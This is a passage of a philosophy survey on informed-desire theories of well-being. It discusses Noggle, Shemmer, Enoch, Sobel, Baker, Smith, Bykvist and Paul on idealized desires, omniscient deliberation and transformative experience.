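Noggle looks for a stopping point by tracing how correction spreads from one kind of case to the next. Everyone agrees that it is a mistake to want a wrench only because you wrongly think it will do the job. Suppose Cathy would love to have a cat but doesn't want one because she falsely believes she is allergic. Her mistake seems to be of the same kind, so the theory should also count desires that a false belief has prevented. If a false belief can prevent a desire that would be good for someone, so can ignorance, as in Dave's case. The same reasoning soon extends to people who lack the right experience, education or character, such as the man too shy to enjoy stand-up comedy.

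By this stage the theorist needs what Noggle calls an ideal observer, who has all the relevant facts and experiences and whatever traits she needs to appreciate them. Since there is no neutral way to choose those traits, she has to consider every option from the standpoint of every kind of person she might become. In Noggle's own example, different events could presumably turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. His observer must therefore consider both outlooks, and she can exclude the neo-Nazi's only if someone has already decided, on other grounds, that it is a bad guide to Noggle's good.

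Any earlier stopping point, such as allowing information but not experience, looks arbitrary because the steps are so alike. Noggle instead looks at what each correction does to the person. Learning that she has no allergy leaves Cathy much as she was, whereas becoming a neo-Nazi would make Noggle someone whose concerns he finds disgusting.

### A core that correction may not touch

Noggle's test is whether a person could have the corrected desire without giving up the concerns that make her who she is. If she could, the change preserves what he calls her integrity. He doesn't mean honesty, or being the same person for legal or metaphysical purposes. A neo-Nazi might have Noggle's body and remember his childhood, but the test is whether Noggle could still identify with him.

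Noggle identifies these concerns by adapting the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web. Beliefs near the centre support many others, while those at the edge change often. Noggle thinks desires have a similar structure. Core desires are usually quite general, such as a commitment to raising a family or fighting oppression. Together with beliefs about how to achieve them, they produce more specific desires, down to the desire to catch a particular bus.

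Correction then means leaving the core alone and fixing the rest. Suppose a woman cares deeply about her elderly father and plans to move him into her house because she believes he is lonely, but he has a busy social life and would hate to leave it. Correcting her belief would remove her desire to move him, but her concern for him would remain and would be the reason for the change. Noggle therefore thinks people should prefer corrected desires because they fit a person's deepest concerns better than her uncorrected ones do, not because they lead to something valuable that actual desires miss.

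The test also makes it easier to say what the corrected person would want. Noggle compares asking what a person would want as a monk to asking what he would want after a lobotomy, because in both cases it is unclear how much of the original person would remain. If his main commitments stay fixed, they can settle how he would respond to a new fact.

The line between core and edge is not sharp, as Noggle admits. A person may have more than one core, and some changes will only partly preserve her integrity. This vagueness is probably tolerable, since many useful distinctions have unclear cases.

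A more serious difficulty is that a single ordinary fact can change someone's core. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes an open and trusting man whose wife has been having an affair with his best friend for years. If he learned this, he might become guarded and suspicious, and want things that don't suit him as he is. If his openness belongs to his core, Noggle's test seems to rule out telling the corrected version of him about the affair. But his desire to grow old with his wife, with his best friend nearby, seems clearly to rest on a mistake.

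Noggle could perhaps stipulate that the corrected man learns about the affair and remains as trusting as before. It is hard to know what such a man would want. He might forgive them both, or he might want a divorce and trust the next person he met. If his core concerns don't settle what he would want, the theory is less definite than limited correction seemed to make it.

### When a conversion would be an improvement

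A conversion, in Noggle's sense, changes the core, so his theory can't count it as good for someone on the ground that she would be glad of it afterwards. Noggle accepts this and distinguishes the question of what would make a person's life go well, given who she is, from the question of what kind of person to be. He compares them to asking what move to make in a game of chess and asking whether to play chess or checkers. Knowing a good move in checkers doesn't help someone in the middle of a chess game. He thinks people settle the second question by appealing to moral ideals or to an idea of an admirable life, and not just to their own well-being.

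Rosati put a harder case to Noggle in her reply to an earlier version of his paper. A man, whom Noggle names Randy, has organized his life around the novelist Ayn Rand's defence of selfishness and has memorized her book on the subject. His family and acquaintances find him rude and dogmatic, which puzzles him, and he very much wants to be less isolated. It seems Randy would be better off if he cared less about Rand, but his devotion to her is about as central to him as anything could be.

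Noggle replies that Randy apparently wants friendship deeply too, so he has two core commitments that conflict. He can ask which fits better with the rest of what he cares about, and he might decide to give up Rand. This would change part of who he is, but by a standard he already held. Noggle borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who rebuild their ship at sea and have to leave most of it in place while they replace a plank.

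This seems right about Randy, but it depends on his being unhappy. Another man might be just as isolated and never have minded it. If he converted to a more generous outlook, he would make friends and think of his earlier life as a waste. On Noggle's theory, his present concerns give no reason to say the conversion would make him better off. Noggle could say at most that friendship would make him a better or more admirable person.

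Noggle's partial answer is that some core desires, including those for love, self-esteem and pleasure, are probably part of everyone's nature. If so, the isolated man may have a deep desire for love that his principles have led him to ignore, and his case is like Randy's after all. The theory could then account for many of the people who seem to need a conversion. But it would also be less individual than it first appeared, and a critic could reasonably ask how we would know that someone who shows no sign of such a desire has it.

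Noggle's account of choosing between lives contains another tension. He suggests that a wealthy drug dealer's life might contain more well-being than an underpaid social worker's and yet be less worth living. But the two lives would probably produce people with different core concerns. If we measure each life by the concerns it would produce, we need some way to compare the results. If we measure both by the concerns the person has before choosing, a life that would change those concerns may do badly simply because it would change them.

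### What an advisor could reasonably recommend

Shemmer objects that Railton's ideal advisor has no standard for adjusting its own wishes to suit the actual person, and that goodwill can't supply one without making the theory circular. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn what would suit John. An advisor's wishes for a less informed version of itself could be just as self-interested.

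Shemmer looks for standards that don't mention well-being. The advisor should have good reason for what it wants the person to want. It should also respect the person's autonomy, at least by never recommending something he could not reasonably accept even in principle. The person doesn't have to understand the justification himself, as long as there could be someone he reasonably trusts who would understand it. Shemmer thinks that an advisor without this kind of justification is imposing its wishes rather than giving advice.

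This condition explains why the actual person may refuse to follow an informed self that has undergone a religious conversion. The convert can report that it has changed and is glad, but another informed self with the same facts might have remained an unbeliever, so the convert's advice does not meet the condition, even if it is sincere. The condition would equally stop an informed self that had lost its faith from recommending unbelief on the same basis, so Shemmer is not saying that faith is irrational.

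Shemmer then looks for a version of Railton's theory that meets these standards. He imagines that he is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is actually bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His informed self supposedly wants him not to want the drink. But he believes it is gin and likes gin, so the new desire would have no basis in his thinking. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable to want such a break in someone's thinking, except to prevent something worse than a mouthful of lemonade. The informed self could instead want him to have the desire on the assumption that he knew everything it knows. This would remove the break but make him identical to the informed self, so the theory would no longer distinguish what is good for each of them.

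Shemmer argues that on Railton's theory the advisor's wishes determine what is good for someone, so they have to make sense before we know what is good for that person. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the advisor as a definition but thinks Shemmer takes the theory too literally. An investigator who used the advisor's wishes only as evidence of what is good for someone could ignore whether the advisor could actually come to have the desire.

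In the version Shemmer finally accepts, the person learns what his advisor wants for him. Something is good for him if the advisor could reasonably want him to want it, knowing that he will hear of this wish and will need a good reason to go along with it. The advisor can easily meet this condition when the glass holds petrol, because a laboratory could test the liquid and the man does not want to die.

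### The trouble with vanilla ice cream

Advice that rests on the advisor's experiences is much harder to justify. Suppose you have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream. Your informed self has tried vanilla, prefers it and wants you to want it. Shemmer thinks your informed self can't justify this wish. Tasting vanilla caused its new preference but doesn't justify it. To justify the advice, your informed self would have to show that vanilla serves some aim you already have or should have.

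Shemmer argues that a desire theory can't explain why vanilla would be better for you by saying that you want to enjoy your ice cream and would enjoy vanilla more. In his view, such a theory should explain what pleasure and well-being are, so it can't rely on a desire for pleasure. He also rejects the answer that you would have preferred vanilla if you had tried it, because a preference can determine a person's good only if the person has it, and you don't have this one.

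Neither objection is very convincing. People do want things that taste good, and they seem to understand this desire without a theory of well-being. A defender of informed desires will also deny that only the preferences someone already has can determine her good, since on that theory some of the preferences she lacks determine it too. Shemmer may be right to reject this, but the ice cream example gives a defender little reason to agree.

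Shemmer has a separate argument about experiences that nobody can check. Suppose a certain ice cream once gave you a particular delight that you want to have again. Your informed self reports that mangoes give it exactly the same delight. The report connects with something you want, but neither you nor anyone you trust could confirm that the two feelings are the same. He concludes that changing your desires because of the report would be unreasonable. This may be too demanding, since people often take a friend's word that a dish tastes like one they already love, and they don't seem unreasonable.

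The informed self's preferences can also change as it goes on living, because each moment brings a new experience. If its advice changed too, there would be no definite answer about what is good for the actual person. Shemmer thinks this leaves only advice that combines the person's own aims with publicly available facts about how to achieve them.

### A film that nobody could have warned him about

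An account this limited gives odd results. Shemmer describes going to see the latest James Bond because he is in the mood for an action film. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler and less violent, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a good drama if he had been in the mood for one. Most people would say the drama would have been better for him. But he wanted a good action film and the Bond film was one, so no publicly available fact could have given him a reason to change his mind.

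In a second example, a man hates gay people, liberals and intellectuals. His informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, has come to respect gay people and wants to move to San Francisco. The informed self thinks prejudice is keeping the actual man from being happy, and most readers will agree. But the actual man would conclude that the isolation had driven his informed self mad, and he trusts nobody who could persuade him otherwise. By Shemmer's standards, the informed self can't reasonably advise him to change.

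The example is awkward for anyone who liked the result in the religious case. Shemmer also describes the reverse situation, in which a gay man's informed self has become a homophobe after its first relationship with a woman and wants him to start changing too. The condition that rules out this advice for the gay man also rules out advice that would probably make the bigot happier. To treat the two cases differently, the theorist would have to say that only one of the changes was an improvement, which is the judgment the theory was meant to supply.

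Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this analysis of well-being or some of our intuitions about it. If we keep the analysis, what is good for a person depends on her current desires and those she has good reason to acquire, in light of her stable aims and information that is publicly available at least in principle. This is less restrictive than Brandt's limit to the evidence of a person's own day, because the information only has to be available in principle. A smoker in 1900 could not have read the research on lung cancer, but someone could in principle have done that research.

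Shemmer's coherent version is close to the simple theory, since both rely mainly on what people already want and on facts about how to get it. Heathwood's theory handles the Bond film better. The viewer stopped wanting to see the film while watching it, as with a Dead Sea apple, so seeing it did him little good. A life in which he went to the drama and wanted to be there would contain more satisfied desire. Heathwood can say this because he adds up the desires in each possible life, whereas Shemmer's advisor has to justify its advice to someone who only wants to see Bond.

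### How far the repairs answer Sobel and Rosati

The simple theory avoids Sobel's objection because no single mind has to know what every life is like. Choosing between the convent and the trading floor still requires some fact about how strongly the nun and the trader would want what they get. The theory also avoids Rosati's objection to a superhuman advisor, but a related worry returns when the theorist compares whole lives. If a convinced atheist would be very satisfied as a nun, the theory counts this in favour of the convent, but she may reasonably feel that the nun's satisfactions have nothing to do with her.

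Noggle's repair mainly answers Rosati. If a woman's corrected self shares all her deepest concerns, she can hardly complain that it is not really her. The repair also gives the advisor a standpoint from which to compare a life of sympathy with one of obtuseness, though that standpoint will depend on the character she already has. It answers Sobel less completely. The corrected self doesn't have to appreciate lives that would require a different core, but it may still have to compare experiences that spoil each other. For example, ten different first kisses might all leave a person's core intact, but she could have only one of them as her first.

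In a footnote, Shemmer says that the version he finds coherent can avoid the argument, which he attributes to both Sobel and Rosati, that nobody could be fully informed. He doesn't explain how, but the reason seems to be that an advisor who can recommend only publicly justifiable ways of achieving a person's own aims doesn't need memories of many other lives. Its advice should also have the pull that Rosati asked for, at least on someone who is thinking clearly, because it appeals to things she already cares about. But such an advisor can't recommend even a flavor such as vanilla, whereas Mill wanted judges who had experienced both of the pleasures they compared. This version meets Sobel's objection by giving up most of the first-hand knowledge that made an informed person's preferences seem worth consulting.

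## Why idealize at all, and whether an all-knowing agent could deliberate, 2005 to 2024

Noggle and Shemmer disagreed about how far a theorist should correct people's desires, but both thought some correction was justified. David Enoch challenged this assumption in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He argued that most subjectivists have no good reason to idealize a person's desires, which means replacing them with the ones she would have under better conditions.

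### A watch that makes the time

If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a watch with a weak battery may show the wrong one. But suppose the time did depend on your watch, so that it was three o'clock because the hands pointed to three. Whatever the watch showed would then be the right time, so you would no longer have this reason to check the battery.

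Enoch compares subjectivists to someone whose watch determines what time it is. If a woman's desires determine what is good for her, they seemingly can't be wrong about it, so it is unclear what informing her would improve. Theorists who use informed desires only as evidence of what is good for her don't have this problem.

A subjectivist might reply that informed desires give better answers. They imply, for example, that drinking bleach would be bad for the person who wants to. As Sobel reports, Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that the answers are right, but he thinks a theory needs something else to recommend it, because many theories could give the same answers. If subjectivists adjust their theory only to make it agree with what they already believe about people's good, the adjustment is ad hoc.

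Lewis had appealed to the ordinary practice of people who, when unsure whether something would be good for them, try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that these people usually assume some things are good independently of what anyone wants, and imagine the option more fully to see how good it is. They may be wrong about independent values, but Enoch thinks their assumption still explains the practice better than subjectivism does.

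Enoch allows an exception for theorists who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a replacement that keeps what is useful in it. He concedes that his arguments don't count against this revisionary approach, although he doesn't say that it succeeds. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Bernard Williams all offered their theories as revisions of this kind. But a revisionist should still explain why her replacement keeps the habit of informing people's desires when it drops the belief that gave people a reason to do so.

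### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel doubts that anyone chose full information to get the answers they already wanted. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a theory would surely choose a more predictable procedure. This is reasonable, though a few easy cases, such as the bleach example, could still have drawn theorists to the idea.

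His main reply is that idealization has its own purpose, which is to give a person an accurate understanding of her options. In his ice cream test, she cleanses her palate for this reason. Experimenters can run the test double-blind, so that even its designer doesn't know which flavour is winning. The only fact the test is meant to get right is what each flavour tastes like to her.

Votes in a song contest similarly make one song the winner, but the organisers still have a good reason to mend a faulty loudspeaker before the judges vote. Mending it helps the judges hear the songs without assuming that any particular song deserves to win. A person forms an impression of an option and then reacts to it with a desire. Sobel wants to correct the impression, which can be inaccurate. The comparison with a watch leaves this step out, because a watch doesn't form an impression of the time and then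 react to it.

Sobel also explains why a subjectivist should care whether the impression is accurate. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She is attracted to a marriage she has falsely imagined. Sobel grants that she wants to marry him in an ordinary sense, but thinks we could also say that it isn't what she "really" wants. If a person's good depends on what she wants, it seems natural to rely on desires that respond to what their objects are actually like.

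It is harder to say which facts belong to an option as it is. Sobel asks for an accurate understanding, "phenomenological and otherwise", so he counts facts beyond how the option would feel. It seems natural to count the affair that Jackie doesn't know about, but not the digestion at Gibbard's dinner party. Sobel can't exclude the digestion merely because the diner won't be thinking about it, since Jackie isn't thinking about the affair either.

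Sobel mentions a second justification, in the spirit of David Hume. Reason discovers what is true, and desires are neither true nor false, so reason has influenced a desire as much as it can once the desire is formed in light of all the facts. Sobel sets this aside because it doesn't seem to be what subjectivists had in mind. Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately. Sobel's preferred justification likewise gives us a reason to let someone taste pineapple before we consult her desires, but no reason to tell her how many pineapples Brazil exports.

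### Whether subjectivists should start from actual desires

Enoch also argues that subjectivism favours actual desires from the start. Railton, for example, thinks that a person's good must not be alien to her. Enoch takes this concern to be about the person as she actually is, which would make her actual desires the ones that matter. In his view, subjectivists turn to idealized desires only because actual desires give bad answers.

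Sobel replies that people seldom find their better-informed desires alien. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, it suits her, even if she has no wish for it now. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might give them a new desire.

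People can also feel alienated from desires they already have, as an addict may from his craving. It is hard to disregard the craving on Enoch's version of subjectivism, because he demands a justification from anyone who counts some actual desires and not others. He demands one from Noggle, who gives special weight to the desires a person most identifies with. Sobel concludes that giving all of a person's actual desires equal authority is a poor way to keep her good from being alien to her.

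The ice cream and restaurant examples are convincing, but they involve very little new information. They don't show that a person would recognise herself in what she wanted after living ten other lives, which is closer to Rosati's worry. Sobel himself says that Rosati's two-tier requirement does better than Enoch's proposal on this point, although he would resist it too.

Enoch answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and other philosophers have looked for different justifications for idealizing. In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen calls Sobel's response partial and develops Hume and Adam Smith's idea that acting on uncorrected reactions causes practical problems, which people solve by discounting reactions formed in certain circumstances. Kauppinen thinks they can do this without assuming that anything is valuable independently of their reactions.

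In the case of well-being, the problem might be that people keep buying things they soon regret. This would probably justify less idealization than Sobel's argument does, since most shoppers could avoid regret by learning a few facts and waiting a day. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how many roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

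### If nobody can have an accurate forecast

Sobel borrows Sidgwick's phrase "perfect forecast" for what the idealized person should have. He accepts that an idealization loses this justification "to the extent that" it can't provide such a forecast. In a footnote he recalls doubting in 1994 that anyone could accurately forecast all her possible first kisses. He adds that Velleman, Rosati and Loeb also took such a forecast to be the point of idealizing.

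This makes the 1994 objection more pressing for Sobel himself. On its own, the objection shows at most that no fully informed self is possible, and a theorist might respond by accepting a slightly less informed self. But on Sobel's later view, a desire has special authority because it responds to the option as it really is. Suppose the informed self remembers the farming village as duller than it would have seemed to a woman who had never left. The informed self's preference for the city is then partly a response to a village that is not part of any life she could lead.

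The words "to the extent that" suggest that an informed desire's authority is a matter of degree. A person's informed desire for pineapple keeps full authority, because tasting pineapple gives her an accurate impression of it. Her preference between the convent and the trading floor would have less. A defender could therefore rely on informed desires for most ordinary choices and claim less authority for them in choices between very different lives.

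Sobel doesn't draw this conclusion. He says that his article leaves serious criticisms unanswered, but that informed-desire accounts nevertheless "remain the most plausible account on the table". These claims are consistent, since every other account of well-being might face worse objections. But the later article gives no new reason to think that an accurate forecast of every life is possible.

### An agent who already knows what she will do

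Derek Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that someone who had all this knowledge could not rationally decide what to do. His main target is the philosopher Michael Smith, who explains all of a person's reasons for action by what an ideal version of her would choose or advise. This ideal agent is perfectly rational and knows every truth.

Smith's ideal agent has to know everything, including her own future actions. Baker points out that Smith can't limit her knowledge to the relevant facts, because he is trying to explain what people have reason to do and so can't start by picking out the facts that bear on it.

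1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she can't deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Any perfectly rational agent is able to deliberate about at least one possible action.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.
4. So no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

If a woman already knows she will take the train tomorrow, considering the bus seems pointless. But she may know this because she has just thought it over and decided to take the train. In that case her prediction is based on her deliberation and doesn't conflict with it.

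Baker accepts this and limits the first premise to knowledge that doesn't come from the agent's own deliberation. A brain scan, an oracle or her past behaviour could give her such knowledge. He changes the third premise to match, since an omniscient agent also has all this other evidence.

Some knowledge of this kind still leaves room for deliberation. A writer may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, but he may still have reason to consider finishing it, in case he shows more resolve this time. Baker therefore changes "knows" to "is certain". An omniscient agent would be certain because she knows she is omniscient, so any evidence against her beliefs must be misleading. She also has to know very long combinations of truths. If she were 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 independent facts, she would be only about 37 per cent sure that all of them were true.

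A critic might object that Baker is confusing what will happen with what has to happen. The fact that the woman will take the train doesn't mean that she can't take the bus. Baker replies that the inference does hold for an omniscient and perfectly rational agent.

- If she will take the train, she is certain that she will, and certain that she will do it by deciding to.
- She can't choose to give up these beliefs, because they rest on evidence and not on any choice of hers.
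- A perfectly rational agent can't decide to take the bus while she is certain that she will take the train.
- So she can't decide to take the bus, and no other option is within her control.

In symbols, Baker's conclusion is *p* → □₀*p*, where *p* means that she takes the train and □₀*p* means that *p* is true in every future she has the power to bring about from now on.

The third step is the most doubtful, because a perfectly rational agent might be able to decide against her own certainty even though she never would. Baker answers that people don't choose whether their attitudes are coherent. Their attitudes come to conflict through wishful thinking, panic and similar failings, which a perfectly rational agent doesn't have. This may not satisfy everyone, since we ordinarily say that an honest shopkeeper could cheat her customers even if nothing in her character would ever lead her to.

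Alternatively, an agent who never makes mistakes might have no need to deliberate. Baker replies that the second premise requires only that she be able to deliberate. He also argues that Smith must grant her this ability, because Smith holds that desires are rational if they would survive well-informed critical reflection. The ideal agent must be able to ask, for instance, whether she is giving too much weight to the near future, and to change her desires if she is.

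Brandt's theory may escape the argument at this point, as Baker acknowledges, because it doesn't require the person to reflect critically on the desires that survive. But the information then seems to have a purely causal effect, which is close to Loeb's complaint about Brandt.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the way

The obvious remedy is for the ideal agent to ignore what she knows about her own actions, but Smith can't give her a reason to do so, since on his theory her choices determine what counts as a reason. A teacher grading an essay does have a reason to ignore the student's taste in music, because it has no bearing on what the essay deserves. Baker compares the ideal agent to an archer, who has reason to aim into the wind to hit a bull's-eye, but not if the bull's-eye is wherever a perfectly straight shot would land.

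Baker argues that the ideal adviser can't know everything about the person she advises while knowing nothing about her own future, because she is an ideal version of that person. To remain ignorant of what she herself would do, she must also not know what the person would do on becoming ideal. In Baker's example, demons are about to torture everyone, and the only way to stop them is to drink a potion that makes the drinker ideal. The adviser can't recommend the potion, because she doesn't know whether the drinker would then fight the demons or join them. The case is far-fetched, but Smith's theory applies to every possible choice.

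One could also settle for an agent who is almost perfect. She might know slightly less, lack the power to control her desires by reflection, or deliberate despite knowing the outcome. Baker thinks this may be the best way to develop the theory, but these three agents could give conflicting advice, and he sees no obvious scale for judging which is the least irrational. Making her slightly ignorant is also difficult, because her future actions follow from the laws of nature and the state of her brain. To be ignorant of those actions, she would have to be ignorant of much else or fail to draw conclusions she could easily draw.

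### Whether the argument reaches a person's good

Baker's objection comes from a conflict between two of the ideal agent's abilities, so it would remain even if someone answered Sobel and Rosati. Sobel doubts that one person could know what all her possible lives would be like, but Baker grants the ideal agent this knowledge. Rosati asks why an actual person should care about the wishes of someone so different from her, but Baker's objection would apply even if the ideal agent shared all of the actual person's concerns.

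He leaves open whether the argument applies to theories that explain only a person's good, such as Railton's. He suspects it is a problem for some of these theories but not others. A theorist with a separate account of reasons could say why the informed self should ignore certain facts, but one who explains all reasons by informed desires could not.

Whether knowing everything is a problem for the informed self probably depends largely on whether that self has to make a decision. Knowing that you will prefer vanilla doesn't stop you from preferring it when you taste it. If a person's good depends only on which life her informed self prefers, that self may be able to foresee its preference without difficulty. Rawls seems more vulnerable, because he appeals to the plan a person would choose after careful deliberation with all the relevant facts. He could reply that which plan the person will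 choose isn't one of those facts.

Theories that require less knowledge are even less vulnerable to the objection that no single self can know everything. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends an idealized account on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if she would be disposed to do it because of that fact when she is rational. His notion of rationality is fairly thin, and at its most basic it is close to choosing effective means to one's ends. This definition does not require anyone to know her own future.

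### What Smith kept and gave up

Smith set out his theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revised it for reasons unrelated to Baker, whom he doesn't cite. He still explains what is desirable by what an ideal agent would desire, and he still holds that moral facts give people reasons to act regardless of their own desires.

He still treats the ideal agent as an adviser, not an example to copy. Suppose a man wants only pleasure, and an apple would give him more of it in the long run than a chocolate. His ideal self would simply eat the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he can resist it only by pinching himself. If the pinch would hurt enough, his ideal self would want him to have the chocolate.

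Smith has given up his argument that all ideal agents would end up with the same basic desires. In 1994 he expected them to agree because good arguments would gradually bring their beliefs about value together. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, so Shinger remains a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist.

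Smith would need to know already what is desirable to say which of the reasoners reasoned badly, but he had hoped to explain what is desirable by what ideal reasoners agree on. In 1994 he suggested that the bad reasoners were guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he never showed how to identify these faults without assuming the right answer. The difficulty resembles the one Enoch raised, because Smith needed an independent standard to tell whether a person's desires had improved.

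Smith's new argument starts from the idea that agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on those beliefs, some better than others. An ideal agent has complete knowledge of means to ends, has self-control, and would go on doing what she has most reason to do in a wide range of circumstances. He argues that she is more secure in this if she wants everyone to have the abilities that agents need and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

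The argument is most plausible when applied to a single life. Someone who doesn't care about her later self might ruin her health or run up debts, leaving that self unable to do what it has most reason to do. The argument is less secure when extended to other people, because their wanting to help you makes your own agency safer, but your wanting to help them doesn't obviously do so. Smith answers that agents are ideal partly because they live among other ideal agents. A critic could fairly say that this assumes much of the cooperation it is meant to explain. Smith postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

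All ideal agents would share these two desires, and Smith now derives moral reasons from them. He no longer expects ideal agents to agree about anything else. A person's other reasons depend on what she happens to want for its own sake. Smith says he was wrong to worry that such desires are arbitrary, because their arbitrariness lets people decide for themselves how to live. This is a significant retreat for a theory of well-being, since two ideal agents could now want very different lives without either being mistaken.

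The revision may also give Smith a partial answer to Baker. In earlier essays he had called the ideal agent omniscient, but the revised agent needs complete knowledge only of means to ends. A chess player could know where every possible move would lead and still have to choose one. But the effects of an action often depend on what the agent does later. Buying flour is a means to having a cake only if the agent later bakes one, so an agent who knew everything about means to ends might still have to know a good deal about her own future choices.

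## Experiences that change what a person values: Bykvist, Paul and Pettigrew

Ordinary choices, such as whether to marry, emigrate or have children, raise two of the problems that Sobel and Rosati found in full-information accounts. A person may have to live a life to know what it is like, and living it may change what she wants.

### Preferring whichever life you don't have

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone wondering whether to marry. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own falls short, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, he will have lower standards and prefer to be married. Bykvist also describes a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. In these cases the disagreement is between possible selves, only one of whom will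 exist, rather than between informed selves at different ages, as in Sobel's.

Bykvist studies such cases with a grid of numbers. Each row shows how a person would rate her possible lives if she were leading a particular one of them. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent. For simplicity, he assumes that her ratings stay the same throughout a life and exclude irrational and purely moral preferences.

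The numbers below are Bykvist's, but the story is only an illustration. A woman can take an office job or join a commune. The office job would leave her feeling rather flat. The commune would make her so cheerful that she would like almost any life, though she would still like the office life slightly more than the commune life.

| | Her rating of the office | Her rating of the commune |
|---|---|---|
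| If she takes the office job | 0 | −2 |
| If she joins the commune | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist shows that two principles conflict, though both seem natural for anyone who bases well-being on desire. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

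1. If she takes the office job, she will be indifferent to her life, so by the first principle it isn't good for her.
2. If she joins the commune, she will favour her life, so it is good for her.
3. So she can't be better off in the office than in the commune.
4. But she would prefer the office in either case, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. By the second principle, the office is better for her.

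The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether each number is above zero, so it doesn't require comparing the strength of her feelings in one life with their strength in the other.

### Whether information would settle it

Knowing more might bring these selves to agree in some cases, as a full-information theorist might hope, but not in all. A single man who learned that he would dislike being married might well stop wanting to marry. Bykvist accepts this for desires that a person wants satisfied only if he will still have them, which is probably how many people want to marry. But some desires express ideals. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years' time usually wants this even if he will have stopped caring about honesty by then. Telling him that he will stop caring won't remove the desire, and his dishonest later self may not share that desire despite knowing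 all the same facts.

A theorist could guarantee that ideal selves agree by stipulating that they want only what is objectively desirable. Bykvist replies that their desires would then add nothing to the account, because a person's good would be whatever was objectively desirable in her life.

The theorist could instead judge the options by the person's actual preferences. The better option for the fiddler would then be whichever place he goes to, Oxford or Sweden. He would have to know what he was going to do before he could work out what he should do, and by then he would have nothing left to deliberate about. Baker's omniscient agent has much the same problem.

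### Letting each self judge only its own life

Bykvist keeps the first principle and gives up the second. To compare two lives, he asks how much the person would favour each one if she were leading it. In the grid, these are the numbers on the diagonal, 0 for the office and 6 for the commune, so the commune is better for her. She will always think the office would have been slightly better, but Bykvist doesn't count her opinion of a life she isn't leading. He thinks her rating of her own life already reflects any regret about her choice.

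Another of his reasons for dropping the second principle is that it can rank three lives in a circle. Suppose a person would rank lives A, B and C, from best to worst, in the order C, A, B if she led life A; A, B, C if she led life B; and B, C, A if she led life C. The principle then makes A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, even though her preferences are consistent within each life.

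This proposal avoids much of Sobel's argument. The nun rates the convent and the trader rates the trading floor, so each has first-hand knowledge of the life she judges and no one has to remember both. But if both women favour their own lives, a theorist still has to compare how strongly each favours hers. Bykvist points out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. This shows that the comparison makes sense, but not how to make it.

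His proposal also favours lives that make people easy to please. Someone who sinks into idle contentment may regret nothing and rate her life very highly. Bykvist can exclude some such ratings, since he assumes that only rational, authentic preferences count, but his verdicts then depend heavily on which changes in preference are authentic.

### Becoming a vampire

L. A. Paul brought these problems to a much wider audience with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In its best-known example, which Paul (2019) retells in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted says he was put off at first by the idea of drinking blood, but is now very happy and is sure you would be too. When you ask him to explain, he says you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one.

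Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches her what something is like when she couldn't have learned it otherwise, as leaving her room taught Mary what it is like to see colour. A personally transformative experience changes her core preferences or her idea of who she is. Tasting a durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, is usually only epistemically transformative. Becoming a vampire is both, and Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both.

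Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. She says that a couple who try to decide by comparing their current life with life as parents can't know beforehand what it would be like to love their own child. She adds that the experience may also change how much they care about their careers, their friends and their sleep, in ways they can't foresee.

Unlike Sobel's informed self, the prospective parents in Paul's example need to know only two lives, and they already know one of them. Their difficulty is therefore much smaller, but real people face it when they decide whether to have a child.

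Paul suggests choosing for the sake of revelation. Someone deciding whether to have a child would ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, instead of trying to predict whether she would enjoy it. She can answer the question about discovery now, because the answer depends on how much she values discovering these things.

Discovery might be a good reason to choose a holiday, but it seems an odd reason to have a child, who has interests of its own. It also gives little help in choosing between two new lives, such as emigrating and joining the army, because both would bring discoveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry attributes this second objection to Agnes Callard, who argues that Paul gives no way to value one revelation above another. Pettigrew (2018), in a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Oxford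 University Press, 2019), adds that Paul began by pointing out that what an experience is like matters to its value. Choosing only for the sake of discovery ignores that value, so the problem remains.

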